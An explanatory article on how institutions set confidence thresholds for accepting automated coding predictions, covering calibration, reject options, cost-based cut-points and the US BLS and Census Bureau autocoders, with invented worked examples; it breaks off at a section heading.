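# Confidence thresholds for accepting automated predictions, and the assurance an institution can require about how scores are calculated

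## Confidence scores, acceptance thresholds and calibration

Many institutions use software to label, sort or match cases, and accept a prediction without further review only if its confidence score reaches a set level, called the acceptance threshold. The confidence score should rise with the chance that the prediction is right. The institution refers any prediction that scores below the threshold to a person, who decides the case. Researchers call this arrangement a reject option, or selective prediction.

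The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has worked this way since survey year 2014 in its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Employers describe each injury in free text, which the Bureau converts into standard codes for the worker's occupation, the kind of injury, the part of the body and so on. A machine-learning model estimates the best code, and the Bureau assigns that code if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set in advance. The model assigned 26 per cent of occupation codes in 2014 and about 92 per cent of all codes for 2021–22.

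*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) uses the job title "firefighter/paramedic" as an example of a description with no obvious single answer, because the official classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics. Suppose the model gives firefighter a probability of 0.60 and paramedic 0.40, and the threshold is 0.80 (all three figures are invented). The model predicts "firefighter" with a score of 0.60, which is below the threshold, so the prediction goes to a human coder.

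Nobody has yet looked at whether "firefighter" is the right code. Had the score been 0.88, the same code would have gone straight into the statistics, and a small change in the calculation is enough to make it 0.88. Measure (2014), in *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*, gives the formula for logistic regression, the method behind the Bureau's first autocoders. The model adds up learned weights for the words and other features of a description, which gives each code y a total z(y), and then converts the totals into probabilities:

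P(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(k)), where the sum runs over all codes k.

Totals of 2.4 for firefighter and 2.0 for paramedic, with the other codes negligible, give confidence scores of 0.60 and 0.40. Multiplying every total by five leaves firefighter as the top code but raises its score to 0.88, so the same prediction now clears a threshold of 0.80. An agency that sets that threshold without knowing how its supplier converts totals to scores has not really chosen which cases its staff will see.

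The reject option goes back to early machines for reading printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) weighted the consequences of the machine's decisions, including rejection, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow's rule, as stated in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), rejects a case when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold.

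Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exact, but a working system only has estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when those estimates are inaccurate.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the available information does not settle the answer, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. The top probability may miss novelty altogether. "Firefighter/paramedic" is ambiguous, and more training data will not help. When the Bureau had its own regional experts code 1,000 cases, pairs of experts agreed only 70.4 per cent of the time on average, according to Measure. COVID-19 was novel, and for survey year 2020 the Bureau had staff code every case that mentioned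 "covid" or "corona", whatever the model predicted. Such a rule can be necessary because the formula above divides a total probability of 1 among the codes the model already has, so a description of something new can still receive a high score for an old code.

### Kinds of score

The Bureau's score is a classifier's estimated probability. Other suppliers report similar figures with less explanation. A coding tool from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) assigns occupation codes to job titles and lists a score for each code in a column headed "SOC Probability". In the sample file, the tool codes a sales clerk in a grocery as a cashier, with a score of 0.99678. CDC's *About Output* defines this number as the score for the expected accuracy of the code. A user cannot tell from the score alone whether 99.7 per cent of the codes with that score are right.

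Some classifiers do not produce probabilities. A support vector machine calculates a score for each code, with no fixed upper limit, and picks the code with the highest score. In his 2014 comparison, Measure found support vector machines about as accurate as logistic regression. An agency could therefore switch from one to the other with little change in accuracy, but its old threshold could not be carried over.

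Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculate a probability for each token. A common confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the whole response. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer produce many unimportant tokens, which can distort the mean, so some researchers calculate it over the tokens of the final answer only. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) test both versions in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. One response therefore has at least two scores. Both reflect the probability of a particular wording, so a correct answer that a model could phrase in ten ways may score low in any one of them.

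A similarity score measures how alike two items are. Face-search software compares a photograph with a database of faces and scores each comparison. The best candidate can score 0.85 even when the person in the photograph is not in the database and the chance of a true match is therefore zero. The chance of a true match also depends on who is in the database, which the score does not take into account.

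An operator can measure agreement between repeated runs without access to the inside of the model, by asking it the same question several times and counting how often the further answers match the first. If six of nine further answers match, the score is 0.67. The operator also has to decide what counts as a match. Zollo and colleagues compare numbers for mathematics problems, and for general questions use a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same. They state that this rate is not a probability of being correct, though it tracked accuracy across the 36 combinations of model and dataset in their experiments. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1. An operator can also measure agreement between different models. *Bayesian decision support for coding occupational injury data* used agreement between two simple classifiers, together with thresholds on the strength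 of their predictions, to decide which of the Bureau's injury reports went to manual review.

Finally, an operator can ask a language model to state how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates that figure in the same way as the rest of its text, and it need not equal the token probabilities or the rate of agreement.

Any of these numbers can work as a confidence score if predictions with higher values are correct more often. This does not guarantee that nine in ten predictions scored 0.9 are correct.

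### Twenty predictions and three scores

The table below shows twenty invented predictions. They are labelled cases, meaning that experts have since established the right answer for each, and fourteen of the predictions were right. Three suppliers each gave all twenty predictions a confidence score.

| Cases | Prediction | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | right | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
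| 10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 11–13 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 14–15 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 16–17 | right | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 18–20 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Coverage is the share of all cases whose predictions the agency accepts. The accepted-case error rate is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong; the research literature calls it selective risk. With score A, the two move together as the threshold moves:

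| Acceptance threshold | Accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Accepted-case error rate | Right predictions referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 15 | 3 | 75% | 20% | 2 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 6 | 100% | 30% | 0 |

Real systems show the same pattern. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) report figures for their own company's model, which picks one answer from a fixed list, on a sample of questions from a public leaderboard. When every answer was accepted, the error rate was 18.5 per cent. A threshold of 0.8 reduced coverage to 67.9 per cent and the error rate among accepted answers to 5.0 per cent. A threshold of 0.9 reduced coverage to 56.0 per cent and the error rate to 2.6 per cent. By subtraction, about 61 per cent of the answers below 0.9 were also right, so a refused answer in this sample was less reliable than an accepted one but still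 more likely to be right than wrong.

A score is calibrated if it matches the proportion of predictions that are right at each value s that it takes: P(right | score = s) = s. Score A meets this condition exactly, since nine of the ten predictions at 0.90 are right, three of the five at 0.60 and two of the five at 0.40. (Twenty real cases would be unlikely to fit so exactly, and would be too few to establish calibration even if they did.) With a calibrated score, the agency can work out its expected error rate before anyone checks the answers. At a threshold of 0.60 it expects 10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3 errors in fifteen accepted predictions, or 20 per cent. The threshold is only the lowest accepted score, though people often misread it as the share of accepted predictions that are right. Here that share is expected to be 80 per cent, because most accepted predictions score above 0.60. In *Autocoding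 the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure claims that the Bureau's model is calibrated, with predicted probabilities approximately equal to the true ones.

Ranking ability is how well a score places right predictions above wrong ones, regardless of the values themselves. Score B ranks perfectly because it gives every right prediction 0.98 and every wrong one 0.95. A threshold of 0.96 therefore accepts all fourteen right predictions and no wrong ones, which no threshold on score A can do. Score B is very inaccurate as a probability, though, because the predictions at 0.95 are never right. An agency that sets its threshold at 0.95, expecting at most one error in twenty, accepts all twenty predictions and gets six errors.

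Score C, by contrast, is calibrated but useless for deciding which cases to refer. Its supplier noticed that 70 per cent of predictions are right and gives every prediction a score of 0.70. The score is calibrated because 70 per cent of the predictions scored 0.70 are right. But any threshold up to 0.70 accepts every prediction, including the 30 per cent that are wrong, and any higher threshold accepts none.

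AUROC, a standard measure of ranking ability, is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one has the higher score, with ties counted as half. There are 14 × 6 = 84 such pairs here. Score A orders 54 correctly, ties on 21 and reverses 9, so its AUROC is 64.5 / 84, or 0.77. Score B has an AUROC of 1, and score C has 0.5, the same as guessing. A supplier can quote a high AUROC for a score whose values are meaningless as probabilities.

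Score B's fault is less serious than score C's because the agency can correct it through recalibration, using labelled cases to learn that 0.98 should be converted to 1 and 0.95 to 0. Recalibration cannot help score C, which gives every case the same value, because all cases would still share one value after conversion.

Ranking also determines whether a stricter threshold improves accuracy. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy among accepted cases if, and only if, the predictions in every band of scores are right no more often than those above the band. The proof uses a weighted average. At a threshold of 0.60, score A is 80 per cent accurate because nine of its top ten predictions are right and three of the next five are, so dropping those five raises accuracy to 90 per cent. If all five had been right, accuracy at 0.60 would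 have been 14 out of 15, or 93 per cent, and raising the threshold to 0.90 would have lowered it to 90 per cent.

Doku tested a confidence signal on real film ratings split by date. The signal was based on how many past observations the system had, and it broke the condition as often as refusing cases at random did. A lot of old data about a viewer doesn't help much once the viewer's tastes have changed.

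### The acceptance threshold and the decision threshold

For yes-or-no predictions, "the threshold" can also mean the decision threshold, which is the probability at which the prediction switches from no to yes. It is often 0.5, but Allahyar and colleagues note that 0.5 is the best choice only when a false yes is as bad as a false no. The acceptance threshold is applied afterwards, to decide whether to accept the answer or refer it.

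An agency might use a model that estimates the probability that an injury report involves a vehicle. It sets the decision threshold at 0.3 to avoid missing such cases. It sets the acceptance threshold at 0.8 and applies it to the probability of whichever answer the model gives.

| Probability of yes | Prediction | Probability of that answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | yes | 0.90 | accepted |
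| 0.35 | yes | 0.35 | referred |
| 0.25 | no | 0.75 | referred |
| 0.10 | no | 0.90 | accepted |

The last row is easy to get wrong. A probability of 0.10 for yes is a probability of 0.90 for no, but an agency that compares 0.10 with its acceptance threshold of 0.8 will refer the case to a person, along with every other confident no. The cases in the two middle rows should go to a person, as should everything between 0.2 and 0.8, so moving the decision threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would not change any accepted case. It would change the provisional answer that the reviewer sees for the case at 0.35 from yes to no.

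Some models can also decline to answer on their own. Their developers add "I don't know" to the possible answers and train the model to choose it when its knowledge is insufficient. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish this from referral, since the developer fixes this behaviour in training, while the user can set the threshold for referral at any level afterwards. If a system has both, the agency controls only part of the system's coverage, because lowering the acceptance threshold does not turn an "I don't know" into an answer.

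## Setting the threshold

An agency can set an acceptance threshold by comparing the harm of accepting a wrong prediction with the cost of reviewing a case. It can also limit the error rate among accepted cases and accept as many cases as that limit allows. If staff time is the constraint, it can send reviewers as many of the least certain cases as they can handle and accept the rest.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three methods lead to the same kind of rule. The agency works out the expected loss from accepting each case, which for a simple right-or-wrong prediction is the chance that the prediction is wrong. It accepts cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and refers those above it. The methods differ only in where they put the cut-off. If many cases lie exactly on the cut-off, the agency may have to accept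 some of them at random to meet its target.

When the agency fixes one of these quantities, it also fixes the others. Gillman's *Decision Criteria for Using Automated Coding in Survey Processing* lists questions for a statistical agency to consider, including what error rate is acceptable and what percentage of cases the machine must code. A single threshold determines both the error rate and the coverage. Suppose an agency using score A from the twenty-case example wants at most 10 per cent error and at least 75 per cent coverage. The error limit requires a threshold of 0.90, but the coverage target requires one no higher than 0.60, so the agency needs a better system or a more modest target.

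### Costs and Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong accepted prediction costs 10, a review costs 1 and a right accepted prediction costs nothing. The units do not matter, because only the ratio affects the answer. Assume for now that reviewers are always right. If the prediction has probability p of being right, the expected costs are:

Accepting: 10 × (1 − p)

Referring: 1

Accepting is cheaper when 10 × (1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.90. With L for the cost of an error and R for the cost of a review, the agency should accept when

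p > 1 − R/L.

This is Chow's rule. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a review at c, which makes the threshold 1 − c. They point out that the agency only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and a prediction is worth accepting whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A score near the top of its range can therefore be somewhat inaccurate without changing any decision, but a small error near the threshold can make the agency accept a prediction it should review, or review one it should accept.

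Like most researchers, Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume that c is below 0.5. When there are two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so an agency should refer nothing if a review costs more than half as much as an error. With hundreds of possible codes, the likeliest may have a probability of only 0.3, so some cases would go to a person even at a threshold of 0.4.

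Reviewers also make mistakes. If they err 6 per cent of the time, a referral costs 1 for the review plus 10 × 0.06 for the errors that get through, or 1.6 in all. Accepting is then cheaper when 10 × (1 − p) < 1.6, and the threshold falls to 0.84. In general, if h is the reviewers' error rate, the agency should accept when

p > 1 − R/L − h.

Each percentage point of reviewer error lowers the threshold by 0.01. The agency should use the error rate for cases near the threshold, which are likely to be harder than average. Suppose reviewers err 6 per cent of the time overall but 15 per cent of the time on cases scored 0.80. Accepting such a case costs 2 and referring it costs 2.5, so the agency should accept it, although a threshold based on the overall rate would send it to a reviewer.

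The costs are often hard to state. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of an error and the cost of a review may come in different units. A clerk's time has a wage, but an injury recorded under the wrong occupation has no obvious price. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat the cost of a review as constant, although it can vary from case to case. An agency that cannot state its costs can still work backwards from a proposed threshold. If reviewers make no mistakes, a threshold of 0.80 implies that an error is five times as costly as a review, 0.90 implies ten times, and 0.99 a hundred times. Officials may find it easier to say whether one of those ratios is absurd than to put a price on an error.

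### Two cut-points for a yes-or-no decision

The rule so far treats every error alike. Now suppose an agency uses a model to decide whether to stop a payment as fraudulent. Stopping a legitimate payment (a false positive) costs 20, letting a fraudulent one through (a false negative) costs 5, and a review costs 1 and always gets the right answer. If p is now the probability that the payment is fraudulent, the expected costs are:

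Acting: 20 × (1 − p)

Dismissing: 5 × p

Referring: 1

The expected loss is 20 × (1 − p) from acting, 5 × p from dismissing, and 1 from referring. The agency should therefore act when p is 0.95 or more, dismiss when p is 0.20 or less, and refer everything in between. If it had no reviewers, it would switch from dismissing to acting at p = 0.80, where both have an expected loss of 4.

Many systems use the same acceptance threshold for yes and no answers. With a threshold of 0.95, they accept a yes when the score is at least 0.95 and a no when it is at most 0.05. The table compares the best policy with three such thresholds on five invented cases.

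| Probability of fraud | Cost of acting | Cost of dismissing | Best policy | Bar of 0.95 | Bar of 0.90 | Bar of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.60 | 4.85 | act | act | act | act |
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 4.50 | refer | refer | act | act |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 2.50 | refer | refer | refer | refer |
| 0.15 | 17.00 | 0.75 | dismiss | refer | refer | dismiss |
| 0.03 | 19.40 | 0.15 | dismiss | dismiss | dismiss | dismiss |
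| Total expected cost | | | 3.50 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 4.50 |

The bar of 0.95 sends every case with a probability of yes between 0.05 and 0.20 to review, although dismissal has a lower expected cost. The bar of 0.80 stops payments when that probability is between 0.80 and 0.95, at an expected cost of up to 4 each, when a review would cost 1. The compromise of 0.90 leads to both errors and does worst on these five cases. An agency can avoid both by asking for the probability of yes and setting its own cut-points, one for dismissing cases and one for stopping payments.

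Referral is worthwhile only if the upper cut-point is above the lower one. With a review cost of R, the upper cut-point here is 1 − R/20 and the lower is R/5. They meet at 0.80 when R is 4. If R is above 4, the agency should refer nothing, dismiss below 0.80 and act above it.

Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, derived a similar condition that also counts the benefits of right decisions. He tested it on 768 diabetes records with seven sets of costs, keeping the cost of a referral at 12.5. In the first four sets, where a missed case of diabetes cost 50 and a false alarm 25, referral was never worthwhile. When he raised those costs to 100 and 50, it became worthwhile for scores between 0.20 and 0.25, and at 400 and 200 for scores between 0.10 and 0.90. After training, he had only about 150 patients left for finding and testing the cut-points, so the direction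 of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. His formula also gives a referred case none of the benefit of a right decision, so large benefits make referral less worthwhile. An agency whose reviewers decide the referred cases should add that benefit back.

Tortorella chose his cut-points using the rates of true and false positives on labelled cases at each possible score, so his method can work with scores that are poor estimates of probability. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend it over Chow's rule whenever the probabilities are estimates.

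### Reviewers' capacity

If reviewers can handle 2,000 of the month's 10,000 cases, the agency can rank the predictions by score and refer the lowest 2,000. The threshold is the score that separates the two groups. Chow mentioned this approach, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, in 1957 as an alternative to weighing consequences. The scores only need to rank the predictions well, so they need not be calibrated, but the agency cannot tell from the ranking alone how many accepted predictions will be wrong. If next month's cases are harder, reviewers will receive more than 2,000 of them under the same threshold.

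Staff may review only a small share of all cases even when the referral rate looks high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Autocoding open-ended text into item codes in the Consumer Expenditure Diary Survey* (2026) describes a system that matches about half of households' diary entries directly to a dictionary. The Bureau estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the predictions from the machine-learning stage will have a low probability of being right and go to a person. That stage handles at most about half of the entries, so reviewers would see no more than about 5 to 10 per cent of all entries for this reason.

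A threshold based on review capacity also implies how much an error costs relative to a review. Suppose the agency can review 2,000 cases a month, which puts the threshold at 0.70. If reviewers make no mistakes, that threshold is right when an error costs 3.3 times as much as a review. If the agency believes an error costs ten times as much as a review, then reviewing one more case with a score just above 0.70 would save an expected three times the cost of the review, so the agency should hire more reviewers if it can.

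*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) applies a review budget to yes-or-no predictions, using two thresholds that work like the cut-points above. The method tries many pairs of thresholds and selects the best pair that keeps the number of cases sent to reviewers within the budget.

They measured performance mainly by F1, which counts false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) equally against the true positives (TP) and ignores correct noes:

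F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Muric and Minton tested 900 pairs of thresholds on each of three invented score distributions, simulating 10,000 cases per run and repeating every run 100 times. When the scores clustered evenly near 0 and near 1, reviewing a fifth of cases gave a best F1 of about 0.93. More review raised F1 further, but by less and less. An agency would need much less review to get good results when most scores were high than when most were low, so it cannot work out how many reviewers it needs from another agency's threshold.

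Muric and Minton then applied the method to scores from their own company's system for deciding whether two records refer to the same thing. They had no correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated the expected number of errors by assuming that the scores were calibrated and that reviewers never erred. This gave an estimated F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3 per cent of pairs under review. The same calculation would give an overconfident system a higher F1, because such a system gives fewer cases a middling score. Muric and Minton say that the exercise shows the procedure runs on real scores, but does not replace a test against known answers.

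The paper describes its formal objective as the number of correct decisions, but the formula counts only true positives, so a system could maximise it by answering yes to everything. A footnote allows other objectives, and the F1 results do not have this fault.

Muric and Minton also work out where the band of reviewed cases should lie. To minimise the number of errors, the agency should review the cases nearest 0.5, in a band symmetrical around that point. To get the highest F1, the best single decision threshold is half the F1 it achieves, so the threshold is never above 0.5, and the band may be lopsided. They leave unequal costs for later work. In the fraud example, where costs are unequal, a review saves most at 0.80, where acting and dismissing both cost 4. An agency with few reviewers should therefore start with cases around 0.80, rather than those around 0.5 that a symmetrical band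 would select.

### A target error rate: average and borderline error

A limit on the error rate among accepted cases applies to their average. Suppose scores are calibrated and the accepted ones are spread evenly from 0.84 to 1. A case scored 1 has no chance of being wrong and a case scored 0.84 has a 16 per cent chance, so accepted cases average 8 per cent error. An agency with a target of 8 per cent can set its threshold at 0.84. If it applies the 8 per cent limit to each case instead, it will set the threshold at 0.92, get 4 per cent error and refer half of the cases it could have accepted. Franc and colleagues prove that the highest chance of error the agency should accept in a single case is never below the target for the average. The gap between the two depends on the distribution of scores.

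The cost calculation also gave a threshold of 0.84 when reviewers err 6 per cent of the time. A case at that threshold has a 16 per cent chance of error. Accepting it costs the same as referring it, because the review costs as much as a 10 per cent chance of error and reviewers' mistakes add another 6 percentage points. If scores are spread evenly above the threshold, accepted cases have an average error rate of 8 per cent, which is higher than the reviewers' rate. Accepting them is still cheaper, at an average of 0.8 per case against 1.6 for a referral.

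A target for average error can let easy cases offset bad decisions on hard ones. Suppose the agency accepts 1,000 cases with scores spread evenly from 0.84 to 1, and expects 80 errors. Adding 1,000 cases that the system always gets right lowers the average error from 8 to 4 per cent. If the even spread continues below 0.84, the agency can then lower its threshold to 0.74 before the average returns to 8 per cent. It would now accept a case scored 0.75, which still has a 25 per cent chance of error, because unrelated cases were easy.

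The agency can guard against this by limiting the borderline error as well as the average, or by setting separate thresholds for different kinds of case. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a single threshold rests on the assumption that the score is equally reliable everywhere. Separate thresholds help when a system is better at some classes than others, or when errors in some classes are more serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a threshold for each class, to compensate for errors in the estimated probabilities, and reports advantages in classifying remote-sensing images. But each threshold needs enough labelled cases of its own, and there may never be enough for a rare occupation.

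### The US Census Bureau's coder

The US Census Bureau based its threshold on a target error rate. Its American Community Survey asks people to describe their work in their own words, and the Bureau assigns more than 2 million industry and occupation codes to the answers each year. Clerks reviewed every case until the Bureau introduced an automated coder for the 2012 data.

*Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding Process* (Thompson, Kornbau and Vesely, 2014) describes how that coder works. It looks up words and phrases in dictionaries built from answers that clerks had already coded. In the paper's example, "waiter in restaurant" appeared 45 times, and clerks had coded it as waiters and waitresses 35 of those times. Where the dictionaries suggest several codes, logistic regression gives each one a score, called PHAT, and the coder picks the code with the highest score. PHAT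 estimates the probability that a clerk would assign the same code, so a wrong code can get a high score if clerks usually make the same mistake.

The Bureau then required clerks to keep their error rate at or below 5 per cent, and the team adopted this as its goal for the machine. It sorted more than 800,000 test records by score and measured how often the machine disagreed with the clerks as it accepted more of them. These are the rates for the final version, after experts had added rules to fix common mistakes:

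| Share of cases coded by machine | Industry codes in disagreement | Occupation codes in disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.01% | 4.49% |
| 40% | 2.12% | 5.30% |
| 50% | 3.96% | 8.35% |
| 60% | 5.39% | 13.43% |

Under the same 5 per cent limit, the machine could code more than half of the industries but fewer than 40 per cent of the occupations. Thompson and colleagues expected it to code 56 per cent of industries and 43 per cent of occupations in production. The occupation figure is slightly higher than the limit would have allowed in this test. Disagreement also differs from error, because some disagreements are the clerk's mistake.

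Published accounts of the older coder give two cut-offs. In the slide presentation *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*, Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026) put the PHAT threshold at 90 per cent, but state on the same slide that cases below 88 per cent go to clerks. In *Improving the American Community Survey's Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process*, Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues (2024) give 88 per cent for both the industry and the occupation model. The working threshold was therefore probably 88 per cent. An answer that scored 0.89 would be accepted automatically at that threshold but not at 90 per cent.

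In late 2025 the Bureau introduced a coder based on Llama, Meta's open language model, which it had trained on answers that clerks coded in 2024. Beckhusen and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.82 gives an error rate of about 6 per cent, the most the Bureau now allows its clerks. The new threshold is lower than the old one, but that does not make it more lenient, because the two apply to scores from different models.

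If the new scores are calibrated, a code at the threshold has an 18 per cent chance of being wrong, which is three times the clerks' limit. Accepted codes would need an average score of 0.94 to produce 6 per cent error, so their scores must cluster towards the top of the range.

Matching the clerks' limit does not guarantee equal quality, because the two rates cover different cases. The machine keeps only the answers it classifies with high confidence, and a clerk might err on much less than 6 per cent of those. Chow's rule compares the machine's error rate at the threshold, 18 per cent, with the clerks' error rate on the same cases plus the cost of their time. Beckhusen and colleagues do not report the clerks' error rate on cases at the threshold.

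The new coder accepts far more cases:

| | Older coder | Language-model coder |
|---|---|---|
| Industry code accepted | 54% | 70% |
| Occupation code accepted | 43% | 68% |
| Both accepted | 28% | 52% |

The clerks' workload depends on the figures in the last row. Beckhusen and colleagues describe a rule for the older coder under which both codes go to a clerk if either score is too low. If the same rule applies to the new coder, 34 per cent of cases go to a clerk with one acceptable code and 14 per cent with none. If an agency accepted each code separately, its clerks would assign one code instead of two in those 34 per cent of cases. Thompson and colleagues note that clerks often use the description of the industry to choose an occupation code, and vice versa, so they would still have to read most of the answer.

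Beckhusen and colleagues estimate the reduction at 32 per cent of the cases sent to clerks, or 500,000 a year. The new coder takes about six hours to run, compared with 20 minutes for the old one, and needs cloud computing, which the Bureau has to weigh against the savings in clerks' time.

### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics chose its thresholds

The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked for the threshold that gave the best overall quality when human and machine codes were combined. In the test Measure describes, a panel of experts established the right codes for 1,000 injury reports that the Bureau had kept out of the training data. For each threshold between 0 and 100 per cent, the Bureau took the machine's code if its probability was above the threshold and the code from the ordinary manual process if it was not. It then compared each resulting set of codes with the experts' codes.

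The twenty invented cases with score A show how much the answer depends on the reviewers. The table gives the share of all twenty cases that end up right:

| Threshold | Reviewers right 80% of the time | Reviewers right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Refer everything | 80% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 85% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 72.5% |
| 0.40 (accept everything) | 70% | 70% |

With good reviewers the best threshold is 0.90, and with poor ones it is 0.60. The machine's predictions are the same in both columns.

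This is Chow's rule with the cost of review set to zero. The agency accepts a prediction when the machine is more likely than a person to be right. Unlike the formula, the test does not require calibrated scores or the assumption that people are equally accurate on easy and hard cases. It does require both a manual code and an expert code for every test case. It is also imprecise, because two neighbouring thresholds differ only in the cases that score between them, and 1,000 reports may contain too few of those to show which threshold is better.

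The results gave the Bureau good reason to automate, because on the expert-coded reports the machine was more accurate than the full manual process, including its regional and national reviews, for all five kinds of code. The table lists Measure's accuracy figures alongside the share of each code that the machine assigned in later years.

| Code | Machine right | Manual process right | Automated in 2014 | Automated in 2016 | Automated in 2018 (estimate) |
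|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 74.3% | 68.3% | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Nature of injury | 88.2% | 82.0% | 0% | 70% | 98% |
| Part of body | 87.4% | 84.6% | 0% | 68% | 96% |
| Event | 61.7% | 52.2% | 0% | 25% | 78% |
| Source of injury | 65.8% | 62.7% | 0% | 14% | 60% |

The codes for the event, such as a fall, show how far this method can depart from a fixed error target. A model that is right 61.7 per cent of the time could meet a 6 per cent error limit on at most 66 per cent of cases, even if its score ranked them perfectly, and on far fewer in practice. The rest would go to a manual process that got nearly half of its event codes wrong. The Census Bureau's method, however, lets an agency save clerks' time by accepting somewhat worse codes up to a stated limit, while a search for the best combined quality does not take that time into account.

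The Bureau of Labor Statistics expanded automation in stages, starting with occupation codes in 2014, then adding nature of injury and part of body in 2015, and event and source in 2016. The share of codes assigned automatically jumped in 2018, when the Bureau changed from logistic regression to neural networks. By 2019 the system covered a sixth code, for secondary sources of injury, and assigned about 85 per cent of all codes, according to the Bureau. The share dipped in 2020 because of COVID-19, then rose to about 92 per cent for 2021–22, after the Bureau added COVID-19 cases to the training data and changed to a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

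## Checking the score against labelled cases

Before relying on a threshold, an agency should check whether predictions scored 0.9 are correct 90 per cent of the time, and whether the error rate among accepted predictions is as low as it intends. It can test both on labelled cases that were not used to train the system. Reviewers label the referred cases as they decide them. Nobody routinely reviews the accepted cases, so the agency needs to draw a random sample of them and ask experts for the right answers.

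### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To check calibration, the agency sorts its labelled predictions into bins by score, then works out the average score and the share of correct predictions in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. Points for calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points for overconfident scores fall below it.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. The first, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The second had 110 layers and was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Training adjusts a network to raise the probability it assigns to the right answer. Once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, more training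 can raise that probability only by making the network more confident. Guo and colleagues think this explains much of the overconfidence, but do not claim to have proved it.

A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number by weighting each bin's gap by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average score in bin b|

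Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. The table applies the formula to 1,000 invented predictions.

| Score | Predictions | Average score | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 200 | 0.60 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 100 | 0.90 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Above 0.95 | 700 | 0.97 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| ECE | | | | | 0.029 |

If the agency merges the top two bins, the merged bin has an average score of 0.961 and 96.0 per cent of its predictions are right, so the ECE falls to about 0.001. The predictions have not changed, but the overconfidence in one of the original bins now cancels the underconfidence in the other.

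Bins that hold few cases can instead make the ECE too high, as Brom (2026) notes in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of models that choose among listed answers. If a perfectly calibrated system scores ten predictions at 0.9, eight or ten of them may easily turn out right, and either result counts as a gap of 0.1. Brom uses fifteen bins of equal width, Allahyar and colleagues use ten, and Zollo and colleagues use twelve with equal numbers of cases. An agency comparing two suppliers should therefore calculate both suppliers' ECEs itself, using the same cases and bins.

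The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability. These are the results for the three scores in the earlier twenty-case example, with a separate bin for each value:

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
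|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0.165 | 0.77 |
| Score B | 0.299 | 0.271 | 1 |
| Score C | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |

Score C has a perfect ECE but is useless for choosing cases. The Brier score distinguishes C from A but ranks B last, even though recalibration would fix B.

Because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, a more accurate model can get a better Brier score than a better-calibrated one. Allahyar and colleagues' model had the lowest ECE of the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard, at 2.0 per cent, but three more accurate models had slightly better Brier scores. Two versions of the Brier score are in use, so an agency should ask which one a supplier is quoting. Brom uses the version that adds up the squared errors over all the possible answers, which ranges from 0 to 2.

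### Calibration near the threshold and within groups

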